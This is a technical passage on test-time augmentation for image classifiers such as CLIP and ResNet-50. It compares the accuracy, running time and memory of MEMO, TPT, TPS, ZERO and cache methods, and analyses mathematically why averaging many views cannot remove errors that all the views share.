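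The anchors draw on a language model and on earlier test images, so the methods compared don't use equal amounts of information. The language model's descriptions, used as text anchors, seem to matter more than the image anchors. On ImageNet, text anchors alone raised TPT's accuracy from 68.98% to 70.52%, and adding image anchors raised it only to 70.53%. On flowers, though, adding image anchors raised accuracy from 70.36% to 71.54%. Someone with a single photograph could still use the descriptions but would have no earlier images for the image anchors.

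The full method reached 64.12% on the natural shifts. It also uses the anchors to make predictions and trains the prompt to match the combined result, so only part of its advantage over TPT comes from selecting better views.

### Plain crops or AugMix?

Selection can only work with the views it is given. Huang and colleagues compared AugMix with plain random crops and flips for both TPT and TPS. The table shows accuracy in percent:

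| Dataset | TPT, plain | TPT, AugMix | TPS, plain | TPS, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 53.77 | 52.03 | 62.00 | 58.47 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.36 | 62.70 | 64.80 | 64.02 |
| ImageNet-R | 76.58 | 76.54 | 79.30 | 79.29 |
| Food | 86.64 | 86.34 | 84.42 | 82.93 |
| Cars | 67.23 | 67.07 | 69.02 | 68.54 |
| Scenes | 65.08 | 65.51 | 63.18 | 63.70 |

Plain crops did better than AugMix on five of the six datasets for both methods, although several differences are tiny. On ImageNet-A, changing the kind of view improved TPS by 3.5 points, far more than 19 extra gradient steps did. Huang and colleagues still used AugMix in their main comparison to match earlier work.

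None of these six datasets contains artificially corrupted images, on which AugMix had the lower error in MEMO's original tests.

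## Why do dozens of views cost so much, and what can be saved?

Using dozens of views multiplies the computation needed to classify an image, because the program has to make every view and the model has to process it. In published measurements with 64 views, the methods described so far took about 30 to 80 times as long as ordinary classification. Choosing among the views produces most of the gain in accuracy, so a method can't simply drop them. But part of the time goes into work that a method can speed up or avoid, such as making the views one after another or passing a gradient through a text encoder.

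### The cost of one image

Using dozens of views takes both computing time and memory. A program makes the views, often on the computer's main processor, and the model encodes each of them, usually on a graphics card (GPU). Some methods then run a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each adjustable parameter. The memory these steps use limits how many views the GPU can handle at once.

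Let $N$ be the number of views, $a$ the time to make one view and $f$ the time to encode it. Let $S$ be the number of gradient steps, $g$ the time for one step and $r$ the time for a final prediction with the adjusted model. The time per image is then

$$T = N(a + f) + S\,g + r$$

Ordinary classification takes only $f$. For plain averaging and ZERO, which have no gradient step, the last two terms are zero. If making a view takes 2 milliseconds and encoding it takes 1, plain averaging over 64 views takes 192 milliseconds, compared with 1 for ordinary classification. The ratio is larger than 64 because ordinary classification makes no views.

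With a long series of images, the processor can make the views for the next image while the GPU works on the current one. The slower of the two then sets the pace:

$$T = \max\big(N a,\; N f + S\,g + r\big)$$

An augmented view of one photo provides no evidence about the object in another, so classifying many images together doesn't reduce the number of encodings per image. With 64 views each, 100 images need 6,400 encodings. The negative augmentations that Deng and colleagues use have no object to preserve, so 100 images can share ten of them, for a total of 110 encodings.

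The methods differ in what they run besides the 64 encodings. The table counts the passes for one image with $C$ classes and one gradient step:

| Method | Image encoder, forward | Image encoder, backward | Text encoder, forward | Text encoder, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ZERO | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPS | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TPT | 64 | 0 | 2C | C |
| MEMO | 65 | 64 | – | – |

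MEMO updates the image network itself, so it must backpropagate through that network for every view and then encode the original image again.

### Why TPT's gradient step depends on the number of classes

All of TPT's class prototypes $t_c$ depend on the same prompt vectors $u$, so the gradient has one term for each class:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(\frac{\partial t_c}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial t_c}$$

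The factor $\partial t_c/\partial u$ requires a backward pass through the whole text encoder for each class. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, ImageNet-A has 200 and ImageNet has 1,000. After the update, the text encoder has to run again for every class. A single ImageNet photograph therefore needs 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the text encoder, in addition to encoding the 64 views.

TPT starts from the prompt "a photo of a" for every image, so an implementation could in principle reuse half of the forward passes. But the gradient and the new prototypes differ from image to image, so it can't compute them in advance.

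TPS never needs $\partial t_c/\partial u$, because its gradient stops at the stored prototypes.

### How long do the methods take?

Zhang and colleagues timed MEMO with a ResNet-50 on four Intel Xeon processors and one NVIDIA TITAN RTX. They compared it with single-image batch normalisation, which needs only one pass through the network. The last column gives the calculated time for 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's validation set.

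| Method | Views | Seconds per image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-image normalisation | – | 0.025 | 21 minutes |
| Plain averaging | 4 | 0.063 | 53 minutes |
| MEMO | 4 | 0.104 | 1.4 hours |
| Plain averaging | 64 | 0.774 | 10.8 hours |
| MEMO | 64 | 0.975 | 13.5 hours |

MEMO with 64 views took 39 times as long as single-image normalisation. Plain averaging took 0.774 seconds, so MEMO's gradient step and final prediction account for only about 0.2 seconds, a fifth of its total. Zhang and colleagues report that when there are many views, most of the running time goes to making them, which their program did one at a time.

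At this speed, running MEMO on all of ImageNet-C, with 15 corruptions at five severities, would take about 42 days on one such machine, compared with 26 hours for single-image normalisation.

For CLIP, Deng and colleagues measured the time to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B/32 version:

| Method | Time | Multiple of unadapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 17 s | 1 |
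| DMN | 22 s | 1.3 |
| Tent | 25 s | 1.5 |
| ZERO | 8 min 51 s | 31 |
| TPS | 9 min 32 s | 34 |
| TPT | 22 min 21 s | 79 |

Only the three slow methods make dozens of views. Tent also takes a gradient step, but only one per batch of images. DMN stores features from earlier images and compares each new image's features with them.

TPS took 41 seconds longer than ZERO, so its gradient step adds little to the time needed to process the views. TPT took 13.5 minutes longer than ZERO, even though ten classes is an easy case for it. The extra time probably doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of classes, because each pass through a network has fixed overhead and a GPU can process many short texts at once.

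Huang and colleagues timed TPT and TPS on the 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-A in TTABC, with CLIP ViT-B/16 on Tesla V100S GPUs. The table shows total seconds by number of gradient steps:

| Gradient steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 1,546 | 2,733 | 3,899 | 6,285 | 12,142 | 23,943 |
| TPS | 1,263 | 1,265 | 1,395 | 2,262 | 4,428 | 8,756 |

The paper's table lists 0.21 seconds per image for TPT and 0.17 for TPS, each with one step. Its text gives 0.35 and 0.21 seconds and doesn't explain the difference. The table is better for comparing the methods because it shows how time grows with each step.

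Each additional step adds about 0.16 seconds per image to TPT's running time. For TPS, each step after the third adds about 433 seconds to the total, but the second step added only two. The GPU was probably waiting for another task that took about 1,260 seconds, most likely making the AugMix views. If so, TPS with one step needs only about 530 seconds of GPU time, and its advantage over TPT is much larger than the table shows.

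DiffTPT takes 21 seconds per image, or nearly 44 hours for ImageNet-A, because it generates extra views with a diffusion model. That is about 100 times as long as TPT takes, and DiffTPT is slightly less accurate on the natural shifts.

### Why gradients need more memory

A network that only makes predictions can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. A backward pass uses those outputs again, so the GPU has to keep them in memory. TPT keeps them for every class description, and MEMO keeps them for every view.

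In TTABC, peak memory was 0.75 GiB for unadapted CLIP, 1.78 GiB for ZERO and 3.80 GiB for TPT. BATCLIP, an online method that tunes normalisation layers on batches of 64 images, used 8.54 GiB. TTABC doesn't include MEMO, but a version for CLIP would also have to store the outputs of many layers for 64 images at once.

TPS used 0.94 GiB according to the same table, or 1.30 GiB according to the paper's text. Both figures are lower than ZERO's, which is surprising because TPS encodes as many views and also takes a gradient step. The difference probably comes from how the two programs handle their data rather than from the methods.

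Farina and colleagues report a much larger advantage, with ZERO running almost 10 times faster than TPT and using 13 times less memory. The corresponding ratios are 2.5 for time in the CIFAR-10 measurements and 2.1 for memory in TTABC. A difference in the number of classes could explain much of the gap, since it affects TPT far more than ZERO.

### What happens when images don't wait?

Most evaluations give a method unlimited time before the next image arrives. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, instead used a stream in which images arrive at a constant speed, as fast as the unadapted network can classify them. A method that takes $k$ times as long can adapt to only one in $k$ batches, and the most recent version of the network classifies the rest without further adaptation.

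They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table shows error rates in percent for some of the methods:

| Method | Relative time | No time limit | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted network | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| EATA | – | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

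DDA uses a diffusion model to clean up each image. EATA resembles Tent but skips images that it judges unreliable or redundant.

MEMO's improvement shrinks from 5.7 points to 0.1 in the stream. It can adapt to only one image in 54, and because it resets the network after each image, the other 53 get the unadapted network's answer. This divides the average improvement by 54. Tent loses less because it keeps its changes, so images it had no time to adapt to still benefit from earlier updates.

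This is a harsh test for MEMO, since few applications receive images as fast as a GPU can classify them. MEMO would not be penalized if the images arrived 54 times more slowly. But the test is generous in one respect, because it ignores the extra compute needed to run a second copy of the network, which classifies images while the first adapts.

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, remove that second copy and measure time in milliseconds. They left out MEMO because they considered its gains unlikely to make up for its cost, but their formulas show how a view-based method would fare. In their strictest scenario, images that arrive while the model is busy are lost, and the score is

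$$U = \alpha \times \text{accuracy on the batches served}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of batches that the method has time to process. On ImageNet-C with an RTX 4080, an unadapted ResNet-50 served every batch and scored 18.2%. ETA, a faster relative of EATA, was 45.6% accurate but served only 41% of the batches, so it scored 18.7%. AdaBN, which only recalculates normalisation statistics, was 31.7% accurate and served 97%, for a score of 30.8%. If MEMO took 54 times as long as the unadapted network on this hardware too, it would serve about 1.9% of the batches. Even perfect predictions could not raise its score above 1.9%.

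A second scenario concerns a user who waits for each answer. The value of a correct answer falls with the delay:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T_{1/2} - \lambda)}$$

$\lambda$ is the ordinary response time, $d$ is the extra delay, and $T_{1/2}$ is the total waiting time at which an answer loses half its value. If a user's $T_{1/2}$ is one second, MEMO's original timings give a $\kappa$ of 0.51 with 64 views and 0.93 with four. For this user, accuracy would have to nearly double to justify 64 views.

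How long a prediction takes also depends on whether the method has to update first. In Sreeram and colleagues' measurements, Tent returned its predictions after 41 milliseconds per batch, compared with 39 for the unadapted network, because it predicts before it updates. The update then took another 56 milliseconds. MEMO and TPT can't postpone their update, because their predictions depend on it.

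Waiting a second per image matters when there are many images, when they arrive quickly, or when the device has little power to spare, though someone identifying a single photograph may not mind.

### Using fewer views

Using fewer views is the most direct way to save computation, because there are fewer to make and encode. With four views, MEMO took 0.104 seconds per image, one ninth of the time it took with 64. Zhang and colleagues tried every power of two from 1 to 128 views on ImageNet-R and found that four or eight were enough for a significant improvement.

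The loss is probably larger for methods that select among random crops. On ImageNet-A, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of views. With a single gradient step, more views added 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS. TPT's advantage over unadapted CLIP on this dataset is 4.2 points, so a version with very few views would lose most of it.

Selection needs many crops to make it likely that enough of them show the object clearly. Suppose one crop in five shows the dog clearly. The chance that none do is 41% with four crops and 17% with eight, but less than one in a million with 64. On average, about 13 of 64 crops will be good, which is enough for a 10% filter that keeps six. With eight crops, 10% is less than one view, so the filter has to keep a larger share or rely on a single crop. AugMix views as MEMO uses them have less of this problem because they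 usually keep most of the object in the picture.

### Making the views faster

Making the views in parallel does not reduce accuracy, since the views stay the same, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to speed up MEMO drastically. By their own measurements, however, even if making and encoding the views took no time, the remaining work would take 0.2 seconds, eight times as long as single-image normalisation.

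In TTABC, making views faster could cut TPS's total time on ImageNet-A from 1,263 seconds to about 530. This estimate assumes that TPS's second step adds almost no time because the GPU would otherwise be waiting for views. TPT would gain much less, because its text encoder keeps the GPU busy for longer than the views take to make. Until views can be made faster, TPS can use the waiting time for a second step, which raised its accuracy from 58.47% to 58.87%.

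Simpler views also take less compute. AugMix needs about 380 operations on average to make 63 views, or about six per view, plus the blending. A random crop with a flip needs at most two per view. Plain crops were also more accurate than AugMix on ImageNet-A, so AugMix is hard to justify there, but this may not hold for corrupted images.

### Removing or simplifying the gradient step

Leaving out the gradient step saves more for TPT than for MEMO. ZERO, which omits this step, took 60% less time than TPT on CIFAR-10. In TTABC, ZERO was one point more accurate than TPT on the natural shifts and 0.9 points less accurate on the fine-grained datasets, so it loses little or no accuracy overall.

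Plain averaging takes 21% less time than MEMO with 64 views and 39% less with four. The effect on accuracy depends on the images. Switching from MEMO to averaging lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points on ImageNet-R but raises it by 0.7 points on ImageNet-A.

TPS, which shifts the prototypes, saves almost as much, taking 57% less time than TPT on CIFAR-10. In TTABC, TPS was more accurate than TPT on the natural shifts, partly because it started from better prototypes, but much less accurate on pets, so it can't safely replace TPT on every dataset.

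None of these changes reduces the number of views, which is why even ZERO took 31 times as long as unadapted CLIP.

### Adapting only to uncertain images

Zhang and colleagues suggest classifying an image in the ordinary way first and adapting only if the model's confidence is below a threshold. If a share $q$ of the images falls below it, the average time per image is

$$T_{\text{average}} = f + q\,T$$

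With MEMO's timings and one image in five below the threshold, this comes to 0.22 seconds, less than a quarter of the full compute time. Zhang and colleagues leave the idea for future work.

The method never corrects a confident mistake. If the model is 95% confident that the dog in the dim photograph is a fox, it keeps that answer without averaging any extra views. The method therefore depends on good calibration, which a model may lose on unfamiliar images. It may also save almost no computation on a series of badly damaged images, because the model may be uncertain about nearly all of them.

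EATA provides indirect evidence that skipping images can work. It selects images using an ordinary forward pass, and it had the lowest error in the constant-speed stream. SAR also rejects unreliable images, but it needs gradients to do so, and its error rose by 7.2 points in the stream, twice as much as EATA's. A test for skipping images is worthwhile only if it takes little compute. But EATA learns from a stream of images, so its results don't show how much accuracy MEMO or TPT would lose by skipping images.

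### Replacing repeated augmentation with a formula

*SEVA* (Hu, Hu and Duan, 2025) calculates the approximate effect of altered copies instead of making them. It builds on a kind of augmentation that adds random noise to the feature vector $z$, the network's internal description of an image, rather than changing the image itself. In the paper's tests on snowy images, training repeatedly on the same unaltered images was unstable. Training on the noisy features improved accuracy steadily, and more than AugMix did, but every repetition added another round of training.

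SEVA replaces the repetitions with one step. Let the logit of class $i$ be $a_i z + b_i$, and let the noise have a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The average of $e^X$ for a normal variable $X$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$. This gives a formula for the class probabilities under noise:

$$\tilde p_j = \frac{\exp\big(a_j z + b_j + \tfrac12 a_j\Sigma a_j^{\top}\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(a_k z + b_k + \tfrac12 a_k\Sigma a_k^{\top}\big)}$$

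The new loss, called augmented entropy, uses these probabilities as weights:

$$\ell_{\text{AE}} = \sum_j \tilde p_j \log \sum_i \exp\Big((a_i - a_j)z + b_i - b_j + \tfrac12 (a_i - a_j)\Sigma(a_i - a_j)^{\top}\Big)$$

Without noise, $\Sigma$ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary entropy. Suppose the only two classes are dog, with a logit of 2, and fox, with a logit of 1. The ordinary entropy is 0.58. If the noise affects both logits equally and gives their difference a variance of 1, the augmented entropy is 0.80. The loss is higher because small changes to the features could easily change the prediction from dog to fox. SEVA also uses this loss to decide which images to exclude from training.

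Hu and colleagues derive the formula as an upper bound on the average entropy over infinitely many noisy copies. One step of the derivation divides the average numerator of the softmax by its average denominator, which is not the same as averaging the probabilities, so the result is better understood as an approximation than a strict bound.

SEVA's reported accuracy gains average 5.1 points when the classes are unevenly distributed over time, 1.5 when several kinds of shift are mixed, and 3.5 when batches are small. But SEVA is not a lower-compute version of TPT, because noise around a feature vector contains no new information from the picture and can't reveal what a closer crop of the dog would show. SEVA also trains on a stream of selected images, so it offers little to someone with a single photograph.

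### Reusing the features of earlier images

Cache methods get additional evidence from other test images instead of from more views. As Huang and colleagues describe it, TDA stores the feature vectors of images that CLIP classified confidently, up to three per class in TTABC. For each new image, TDA compares the image with the stored vectors and adds the result to CLIP's logits. A photo of a dog may resemble an earlier, clearer one more closely than it resembles the text "a photo of a dog". A second cache, with up to two vectors per class, helps rule out classes that CLIP might confuse.

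Comparing an image with every vector in the two caches takes far less computation than encoding another view. With 1,000 classes, the caches hold at most 5,000 vectors of 512 numbers, or about 10 megabytes. DMN, the cache method in the CIFAR-10 measurements, took only 1.3 times as long as unadapted CLIP. TDA's resource use in TTABC is harder to interpret, because its settings there also include filtering augmented views. It used 1.34 GiB of memory, less than ZERO or TPT.

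The next table shows accuracy in percent in TTABC, with CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Method | ImageNet-A | Natural-shift average | Satellite images | Fine-grained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 47.87 | 57.20 | 42.02 | 63.76 |
| DMN | 48.40 | 57.81 | 46.36 | 64.81 |
| TDA | 48.83 | 58.50 | 54.14 | 66.49 |
| TPT | 52.12 | 59.91 | 42.04 | 64.99 |
| ZERO | 56.08 | 60.93 | 37.20 | 64.11 |

A cache is a good substitute for views on the fine-grained datasets, where TDA beats both TPT and ZERO. But TDA does much worse than ZERO on ImageNet-A, whose photographs have little in common and often benefit from a closer crop.

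A cache also starts empty and takes time to fill, and its contents depend on which images come first. On ImageNet-A, TDA reached 49.51% when the images easiest for CLIP came first and 48.11% when the hardest came first.

### Choosing a finer image encoder

A better encoder might help more than using 64 views, so it is worth checking first. CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/32 divides an image into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 into 196, so encoding an image with ViT-B/16 takes roughly four times as much computation.

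On ImageNet-A, switching from ViT-B/32 to the finer ViT-B/16 encoder improved accuracy more than adding views to ViT-B/32 did, and took a fraction of the compute. Huang and colleagues measured 29.51% for unadapted ViT-B/32 and 47.87% for unadapted ViT-B/16 with a single view. With ViT-B/32, ZERO reached 37.37% and TPS reached 39.81%, the best result of any method they tested with that encoder. Adding views can still help ViT-B/16, which reached 56.08% with ZERO.

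## Which errors can averaging remove in principle?

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one view to the next, because they partly cancel. It does not remove an error that all the views share, no matter how many views are added.

Suppose a classifier should score dog 1.0 higher than fox on the dim photograph, but on three views dog's lead is 0.2, −0.9 and −0.5. The errors are −0.8, −1.9 and −1.5. Each is the sum of a shared error of −1.4 and a view-specific error of +0.6, −0.5 or −0.1. Averaging cancels the view-specific errors but leaves the shared one, so fox scores 0.4 higher on average. A crop that cuts off the dog's ears produces an error specific to that view, while grain covering the whole photograph can produce an error shared by all the views.

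### The variance of an average

Take $K$ views of each image, and let $e_i$ be the error in a score on view $i$. Over many images, suppose each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. A high $\rho$ means that if one view of an image makes fox look too likely, the others usually do too. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $K$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, so

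$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}{K^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

*Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, gives an equivalent derivation and notes that $\rho$ can stand for the average correlation if the correlation varies between pairs.

Only the term with $K$ in it shrinks as views are added, so the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The table shows how much of a single view's variance remains:

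| Correlation | 4 views | 64 views | Unlimited views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 50.8% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 90.2% | 90% |

If the errors of different views have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 64 views reduces the variance slightly less than averaging two independent views would. Farina and colleagues suggest combining ZERO with retrieved or stored images, whose errors should be less correlated than those of crops from one photograph.

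A similar limit applies to the error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it for groups of language models whose errors depend on correlated normal variables. If each model has error rate $\varepsilon$, the error rate of an unlimited group is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the earlier example of the jury theorem, where the model misclassifies 30% of views, a vote among 19 independent views was wrong only 3.3% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the error rate can't fall below 22.9%, even with unlimited views and the best possible rule for combining them.

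The variance also leaves out any error that is the same for every image. If noise shifts the prediction for every image towards fox by an amount $b$, the mean squared error of the average is $b^2$ plus the variance above, and averaging doesn't reduce $b^2$. Such a constant shift can cause prediction bias, the tendency to assign corrupted images to a few classes too often.

### When is an average better than a single prediction?

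Kimura (2024), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, analyses plain averaging for squared error. The error of the averaged prediction equals the mean error of the individual views' predictions minus their disagreement, which is the mean squared distance of those predictions from their average. For example, if the correct value is 1 and two views give 0.6 and 0.8, their mean squared error is 0.10. Their average of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by the disagreement of 0.01. If both views gave 0.7, averaging would not reduce the error.

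The averaged prediction never has a higher squared error than a typical view. Kimura also proves that averaging $K$ views reduces this error to $1/K$ of a typical view's if the views' errors have a mean of zero and are uncorrelated. But all the views pass through the same model, so Kimura expects their errors to be highly correlated. In a small simulation with a correlation of 0.99, removing one view left the error unchanged or lower about 49% of the time.

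Like the similar inequality of Farina and colleagues, this result compares the average with a typical view and not with the original image. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) gives a condition under which averaging also improves on the original. The condition is exact invariance, which means that altered images follow the same distribution as unaltered ones. If $f(X)$ is the model's output for a random image and $\bar f(X)$ is its average over all alterations $g$, then

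$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big]$$

The last term is the variance among views of the same image. Averaging removes exactly this term and leaves the bias unchanged.

Left-right flips roughly meet the condition, because dogs face left about as often as right. Small random crops don't meet it, because many of them miss the dog and show only carpet. Averaging over such crops can change the bias as well as the variance, for better or worse.

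### A model with shared corruption

A simple model shows what the limit means for accuracy. Let the feature of view $i$ be a single number:

$$v_i = v_{\text{signal}} + v_{\text{corr}} + n_i$$

The class signal $v_{\text{signal}}$ has variance 1 and is positive for dogs and negative for foxes. The corruption part $v_{\text{corr}}$ has variance $s^2$ and is the same in every view. The view noise $n_i$ has variance 1 and differs between views. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The classifier predicts dog if the feature is positive.

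The signal and corruption parts come from a model in the Panda paper by Deng and colleagues, and the view noise is added here for illustration. For CLIP, the number corresponds to the image vector's position along the direction from the fox prototype to the dog prototype. Corruption that moves the vector at right angles to this direction doesn't affect the choice between the two classes.

Averaging $K$ views leaves the signal and the corruption as they were and reduces the variance of the view noise to $1/K$. The total error then has standard deviation $t = \sqrt{s^2 + 1/K}$. To find the accuracy, write the error as $t z$, where $z$ has variance 1, and plot each image as a point with the signal on one axis and $z$ on the other. The points are spread evenly in all directions. Among dog images, the angle $\theta$ from the signal axis is therefore uniform between −90° and 90°. The classifier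 is right when the signal plus $t z$ is positive, or $\tan\theta > -1/t$, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{s^2 + 1/K}}$$

| Corruption | 1 view | 4 views | 64 views | Unlimited views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($s=0$) | 75.0% | 85.2% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Moderate ($s=1$) | 69.6% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Strong ($s=2$) | 63.4% | 64.4% | 64.7% | 64.8% |

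Averaging 64 views raises accuracy by 21 percentage points without corruption, 5.3 at $s=1$ and 1.3 at $s=2$. Averaging can therefore improve accuracy on corrupted images even though it removes none of the corruption. At $s=1$, four views achieve about two thirds of the possible gain. With 64 views, halving the corruption part to $s=0.5$ would raise accuracy from 74.9% to 84.9%.

Averaging makes the model's answer for an individual image more consistent, and the sign of the shared part determines whether that answer is usually right or wrong. Suppose a dog photograph has a signal of 0.6 and a corruption part of −0.4, so the shared part is +0.2. A single view is right 58% of the time, and the average of 64 views is right 95% of the time. If the corruption part is −0.9 instead, the shared part is −0.3, and accuracy falls from 38% with a single view to less than 1% with the average of 64.

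### Where the model is too simple

The formula describes averages of features or logits. Averaging probabilities instead can give a different answer because softmax isn't linear. Voting has the same limit as averaging in this model, because with many views the majority follows the sign of the shared part.

Corruption also varies between views. Enlarging a crop of half a photograph's width to the model's input size makes the grain twice as large as in the full view. The model may react differently to coarse and fine grain, so part of the corruption's effect can vary between views and partly cancel. Some alterations may even reverse part of a corruption. For example, stretching the brightness range can restore some of the contrast that fog removed. In such cases, averaging could exceed the limit in the table.

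Other simplifications make the model overestimate the benefit of averaging. It treats the original image as a view like any other, although a random crop is often harder to classify. It also sets the mean of the corruption part to zero, so the corruption doesn't favour one class overall.

### Finding a better view is different from reducing noise

A crop can also help by making the object larger. If a dog covers a tenth of the photograph, it fills about 20 of CLIP ViT-B/16's 196 patches. In a crop that covers a fifth of the photograph and contains the whole dog, it fills about 98. If the photograph has more pixels than the model's input, the crop also keeps detail that shrinking the whole photograph would remove. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, smaller than the model's input, so cropping them enlarges the object but doesn't preserve any extra detail.

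In the model, a good crop increases the class signal. Ignoring view noise, the whole picture gives 75% accuracy at $s=1$. A crop that doubles the signal and leaves the corruption part unchanged raises accuracy to 85.2%, which averaging views with the original signal cannot achieve. But the method has to find that crop. If one crop in five doubles the signal and the other four show only carpet, averaging all five reduces the signal to 0.4 times its original value, and accuracy falls to 62.1%.

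Choosing a good crop is a search, which needs only a few good views and a way to recognise them. It doesn't depend on cancelling errors, which works best when every view is informative and the method uses them all. Most of the gain on ImageNet-A came from selecting views, which fits search better. A large gain on difficult clean photographs is therefore weak evidence that averaging will help with noise, since even the best crop of a noisy photograph is noisy.

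### When averaging turns right answers into wrong ones

*Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) examined which predictions averaging changes. The study combined two flips, five crop positions and three scales to make 30 versions of each image, with a maximum zoom of only 10%. Averaging nearly always improved overall accuracy, but for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels it changed were incorrect.

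Crops shifted predictions towards small or off-centre objects. One photograph had the label "palace", but the averaged prediction was "dome". If the label had been "dome", the same shift would have corrected an error. Zooming in also made the model confuse similar classes. Its prediction for an Egyptian cat changed to "tabby" when the crops emphasised the cat's fur.

On a dataset of flowers, averaging helped roses most, because crops preserve the texture of the petals. It harmed bougainvilleas most, because some crops leave out their distinctive white stamen. Augmentation can therefore introduce an error that many views share, even when the original image has no corruption.

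Shanmugam and colleagues reduce such errors by learning a weight for each alteration, or for each combination of alteration and class. This raised accuracy by up to 2.5%. Learning the weights requires labelled images that resemble the test images, so the method doesn't suit someone who has only one unlabelled photograph of an unfamiliar kind.

*I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports much greater harm on medical images. Averaging 50 altered views lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest drop, from 87.0% to 55.4%, was for a ResNet-18 on images of colorectal tissue. Replacing the original with a single altered view lowered accuracy by up to 43 points, so averaging recovered only about 11 of them. Medeiros interprets the remaining drop as bias, because averaging more views would have corrected errors that varied randomly between them.

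Medeiros attributes the harm mainly to batch normalisation, because the networks had learned their statistics from unaltered images. That can't be the whole explanation, since two simpler models without it also lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on images of blood cells. The images were only 28 pixels square and the models had no large-scale pretraining, so the same alterations may harm CLIP much less. Including the original image in the average greatly reduced the harm from one altered view, but the benefit was smaller with ten or more.

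### How a confidence filter can strengthen a shared error

A confidence filter helps the search when CLIP is more confident on views that show the object clearly. When the views share an error, the filter can strengthen it. For the dog photograph with a shared part of −0.3, about 62% of all views favour fox. If confidence increases with the feature's distance from zero, 78% of the most confident tenth favour fox, and their average feature is −1.24, compared with −0.3 for all views. The filter would strengthen a correct tendency in the same way.

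In this example the filter makes a wrong answer more extreme, but a filter can also cause a new error if the corruption makes the model confident. Suppose a model must choose between dog and fox, and three noisy crops that show the dog give dog probabilities of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. A fourth crop shows only a grainy wall, but the model mistakes the grain for fur and gives fox a probability of 0.90. The average of all four crops still favours dog, at 0.51, but a filter that keeps only the most confident crop changes the answer to fox. The model is less certain about the crops with the dog because they contain evidence for both classes, while the fourth contains only grain.

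Deng and colleagues argue that selecting confident views and averaging their CLIP image vectors can increase the influence of the corruption. Farina and colleagues acknowledge that selecting confident views can't help when overconfidence makes the averaged prediction unreliable. Giving confident views more weight carries a similar risk. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* reports that equal weights were more robust than weights based on entropy, and attributes this to poor calibration. Those experiments combined word predictions, so they support the general concern about confidence but don't show how often selecting confident views strengthens the effects of noise or blur.

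## Does averaging remove the effects of image corruption?

Zhang and colleagues tested plain averaging and MEMO on ImageNet-C with four networks. Plain averaging made all four perform worse, while MEMO improved them. The table gives the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. The last three columns include single-image normalisation, which mixes the test image's statistics into the batch-normalisation layers.

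| Network | Unadapted | Plain averaging | Normalisation alone | With entropy step, no views | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 trained with MoEx and CutMix | 74.8 | 75.7 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 49.8 |
| RVT*-small | 49.4 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 40.6 |

For the standard ResNet-50, normalisation accounts for 5.3 points of MEMO's 6.8-point improvement. An entropy step on the original image adds 1.0 point, and using augmented views in that step adds only 0.5 more. The other two ResNet-50s gained 0.8 and 0.9 points from the views.

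RVT*-small, a vision transformer, behaves differently. Normalisation lowers its mCE by only 1.4 points, and MEMO lowers it by a further 7.4, but averaging predictions over the same kind of views raises it by 3.6. A likely reason is that MEMO classifies the original image, while plain averaging includes predictions on corrupted images that AugMix has altered further. The views can then help adapt the network even if it classifies them badly. Testing this conjecture would require measuring the network's accuracy on individual views.

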